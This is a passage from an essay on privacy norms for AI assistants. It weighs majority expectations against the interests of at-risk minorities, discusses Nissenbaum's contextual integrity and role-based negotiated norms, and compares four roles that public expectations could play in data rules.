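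Gains in one capability couldn't make up for losses in another. In the proposal's example of American workplaces, a data flow that supports workers' bodily health may also erode their affiliation. Under this standard, the flow would be unjust if it pushed workers below the minimum for affiliation, even if most of them had come to accept it. Somebody would still have to set the minimums, and the researchers have not yet developed a full method for assessing whether a flow breaches them.

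### Majorities that are not at risk

A majority can also give too little weight to a danger it doesn't face, even if it is well informed and hasn't adapted its expectations to its circumstances. Suppose 100 people say whether an assistant may mention a friend's illness, and five of them have a stigmatized illness. If 76 of the other 95 approve but only one of those five does, 77% approve overall. A developer could then report strong support for a practice that four of the five people most at risk reject.

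*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses several ways to count such answers differently. A developer could recruit annotators from the people most directly affected or, when disagreement is serious, give all the weight to those who object most strongly. It could also give some people a veto, such as copyright holders whose work a majority would happily copy. In the example, approval would fall from 77% to 50% if the two groups had equal weight, and to 20% if only the people who are ill counted.

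One justification for this is fairness, and another is that people who face a harm tend to know more about it. Someone who has lost a job after a colleague mentioned their illness knows something about disclosure that a healthy respondent may never have considered. Five people are too few to represent a group, so researchers would need to recruit many more people who face the harm than a representative sample contains.

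Giving all the weight to the strongest objector goes too far as a general rule, because one person could then block the reporting of a contagious disease. Secrecy can also hurt the people most at risk, as in the paramedic's case, so a developer should ask them before deciding that secrecy is in their interest.

### Norms that block useful practices

Following expectations can also prevent beneficial uses of data. Suppose most people object to assistants reading messages from non-users. A rule based on this objection would stop an assistant from checking incoming mail for fraud, since it has to read even a friend's message to know that it is harmless. The three-level evaluation could support a narrow exception that lets the assistant check for fraud without storing any data or using it for another purpose. Nissenbaum includes the evaluation partly because a theory that always opposed breaches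 of existing norms would reject many beneficial new flows of information.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that a theory built on norms can't identify violations in established practices. On this view, if posting photographs online is normal, the theory gives no grounds for objecting to it, even after AI models make it easy to turn those photographs into fake pornography. The complaint overlooks Nissenbaum's fourth tenet, under which an evaluator can question established norms. But the example exposes a gap in the five parameters, since the recipient and the type of information can stay the same while the use changes. Nissenbaum increasingly thinks the theory may need a parameter for use.

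Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that we should preserve the norms of established settings rather than treat AI as ethically new. This warning is useful because a company that calls its product unprecedented may be trying to escape norms that fit it. A human secretary may read an employer's letters but shouldn't gossip about their contents, and it is hard to see why an AI assistant should have more freedom.

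### Norms negotiated for a role

The comparison with a secretary is close to Zhi-Xuan and co-authors' own proposal. They think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. In their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and respects other people's values. It might refuse a user's request to harm somebody directly.

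This changes the purpose of human ratings. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors observe that annotators usually judge how well an answer meets some standard, such as helpfulness, rather than what they would want for themselves. A system can therefore use the ratings as data to learn the standard. PrivacyAlign's labels could help an agent learn discretion, but a good argument about what discretion requires could justify overriding them.

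The test for a standard is whether each person it affects could accept its justification. If the rule allowed assistants to pass on a third party's diagnosis whenever it might interest someone, the friend could reasonably reject it, because it would seriously harm him for someone else's slight convenience. The woman could hardly reject a rule that required a good reason for sharing the diagnosis, since she can still tell the organiser herself, and the organiser loses almost nothing. This argument doesn't depend on how many people share the friend's position, so it avoids the problem with the 77% majority.

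Real negotiations may fail. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), formal models show that no single objective can satisfy all stakeholders. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors reply that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where people haven't agreed, a system could follow the norms they *would* agree to. This is workable for the friend's diagnosis, where the interests are lopsided, but risky for training data, because a developer that judges what people would agree to may well conclude that everybody would have agreed to its plans.

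### The democratic case

This is a good reason to involve the public. People who live under a rule should have a say in it, and the friend can't vote out an AI company's leaders. Developers also benefit from permissive data rules. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a powerful system reflects only the values of the people who build it.

Consulting experts would partly solve this problem. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that reaching consensus on privacy norms may require discussion among groups such as academics, government representatives and industry professionals, but they don't mention ordinary members of the public. Experts may understand better than anyone what a model can infer from a message, but that doesn't tell them how much it matters to the friend if his walking companions find out.

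The democratic argument is about authority as well as accuracy. Citizens may have a duty to obey a tax law they think mistaken, because they had a say in choosing the legislature and can help replace it. A company's survey has little of this authority. The company writes the questions, chooses the sample and decides what to do with the results, while respondents usually can't hear each other's arguments or repeal the rule later. Deliberation lets respondents hear those arguments, but it doesn't give them the power to make a company comply.

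The democratic case is therefore stronger for public control over data rules, through a legislature or a regulator that answers to one, than for obeying any particular poll. Democracies also protect some rights from majorities, so supporting democracy doesn't require letting 77% of people decide what happens to the other 23%. Where no law exists, though, a published survey is better than a developer's private opinion, because outsiders can at least check it.

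### Four roles for expectations

Expectations could be the *sole standard*, so the majority's view decides. They could be a *presumption*, to be followed unless someone shows good reason not to. They could be a *veto*, so public objection blocks a practice but public approval isn't enough to permit it. Or they could be a *warning signal*, which obliges the developer to review a practice but not to change it. The table applies these four options to three cases, with invented levels of support.

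| Role of expectations | Telling the organiser the diagnosis (90% object) | Reporting a contagious disease to health officials (60% object) | Telling an employer that a worker seems stressed (70% accept, after years of monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole standard | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Presumption | Forbidden | Permitted if the three-level evaluation supports it | Permitted unless a challenge succeeds |
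| Veto | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not settled, so other tests apply |
| Warning signal | Reviewed | Reviewed | No review |

All four roles at least flag the first case, so that case doesn't help much in choosing between them. The sole standard does badly in the other two cases, because it blocks a report that could protect many people and allows one that workers may accept only because they are used to being watched.

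An expectation could be presumed to hold unless someone successfully challenges it. This approach is closest to Nissenbaum's view and handles the contagious disease example best. Its weakness is that it relies on someone to bring the challenge, and monitored workers may be too resigned or too afraid of their employer to do so. An independent body should therefore be able to act for them, and the developer should not decide whether a challenge succeeds.

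A veto gives the workers more protection, since their acceptance doesn't count as permission. But it can block useful practices, although a legislature could make exceptions, as American law does for certain diseases. A warning signal is the weakest of the four because a company can review a practice and continue it anyway. It also fails to flag the workers' case at all. It is most useful for practices so new that people have barely formed a view, where a binding rule would give their first reactions too much weight.

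The best role for a public expectation depends on the consequences of a mistake. If an assistant leaves out something about a third party, this usually does little harm and the user can add it later, so a veto is appropriate, with exceptions for emergencies and legal duties. Training on the friend's message is harder to reverse, which is a reason to let public objection block that too. Blocking fraud checks exposes people to losses, so a presumption that an independent body can overturn makes more sense for them.
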